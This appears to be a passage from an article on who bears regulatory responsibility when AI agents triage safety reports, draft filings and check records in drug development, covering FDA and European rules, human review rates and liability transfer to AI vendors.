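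Having a person check the agent's work helps only if that person can see what the agent missed. Suppose a company receives 50 serious reports a year, an employee working alone recognizes 90% of them and an agent recognizes 98%. If the employee reads only what the agent flags, together they catch

0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%

The company would miss about six reports a year, compared with five if the employee worked alone. With fewer messages to read, the employee might read more carefully and recognize 97% of the reports among them, which would cut the misses to between two and three a year. If both read every message and made their mistakes independently, they would miss about one report in ten years. That would give up most of the time savings, but safety reports justify the extra time.

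### When an error enters a filing

The sponsor is also responsible for the accuracy of its filings. An AI agent may draft an application, but a representative of the company signs it. The FDA's rules on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) require each electronic signature to belong to one person. They also require companies to validate their systems and keep a time-stamped history of changes that keeps earlier entries visible. European manufacturing rules set similar requirements for computer systems.

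These rules apply to records that regulators require, such as trial data and manufacturing records. An ordinary program timeline usually isn't a required record, so software like Orchestra's can stay mostly outside the rules if the official records are kept elsewhere.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA tells companies to consider how strongly a decision relies on an AI model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The guidance doesn't cover drug discovery, or operational uses like allocating staff or drafting a submission, provided those uses don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. A scheduling agent would normally be exempt, but the exemption would be hard to claim for an agent that decides which safety emails a doctor reads, because it could affect patients.

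In its 2024 paper on AI, the European Medicines Agency also makes the company responsible and expects close human supervision when AI drafts a medicine's official product information. In January 2026 the agency and the FDA published ten non-binding principles for AI in drug development, which include matching the checks to the risk and continuing them for as long as the model is in use. Stricter draft European manufacturing rules from July 2025 would keep large language models out of tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. Enveda's record checker would probably still be allowed, because people judged each problem it flagged.

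The EU's AI Act exempts AI built and used only for scientific research, but it classes software that monitors or evaluates workers as high-risk. A company's scheduling agent might therefore fall under the high-risk rules if the company rated staff by the deadlines they missed.

RAPS's *AI in regulatory* reports that experts at a conference for regulatory staff likewise advised companies to match their checks to the risk and keep testing after the first validation. Continued testing matters because the models change quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Rosalind less than two months after GPT-Rosalind left preview, although customers can keep the older model for existing work. With Claude Fable, a safeguard can switch models partway through an analysis. IntuitionLabs (2026) recommends recording the exact model, the time and any such switch, and repeating important analyses.

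Claude Science has a separate agent that flags wrong citations and numbers it can't trace. That should catch some errors before a filing, but if both agents misread a table in the same way, the checking agent will miss the error. A human reviewer still needs to compare the important figures with the original data.

### Could the lab take on the responsibility?

A company could try to recover its losses from the AI lab, depending on their contract. Under the terms of OpenAI's program for its general models, however, customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the rules. That clause deals with misuse, so it doesn't settle who pays when an approved user gets a wrong answer.

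US rules allow a sponsor to transfer duties, such as checking safety reports and preparing FDA filings, to a contract research organization. The transfer must be in writing, and any duty the agreement doesn't mention stays with the sponsor. The organization answers to the FDA for the duties it accepts. In Europe, a sponsor can delegate the work but remains responsible for it.

Selling a subscription to an agent transfers none of these duties. But if OpenAI agreed in writing to monitor a customer's safety reports, it could become a contract research organization under US rules, and the FDA could act against it if its agent missed a report. Anthropic may face this responsibility sooner. If it sponsors the first human trial of its muscular dystrophy antibody itself, it will be responsible to the FDA for its own mistakes and Claude's.
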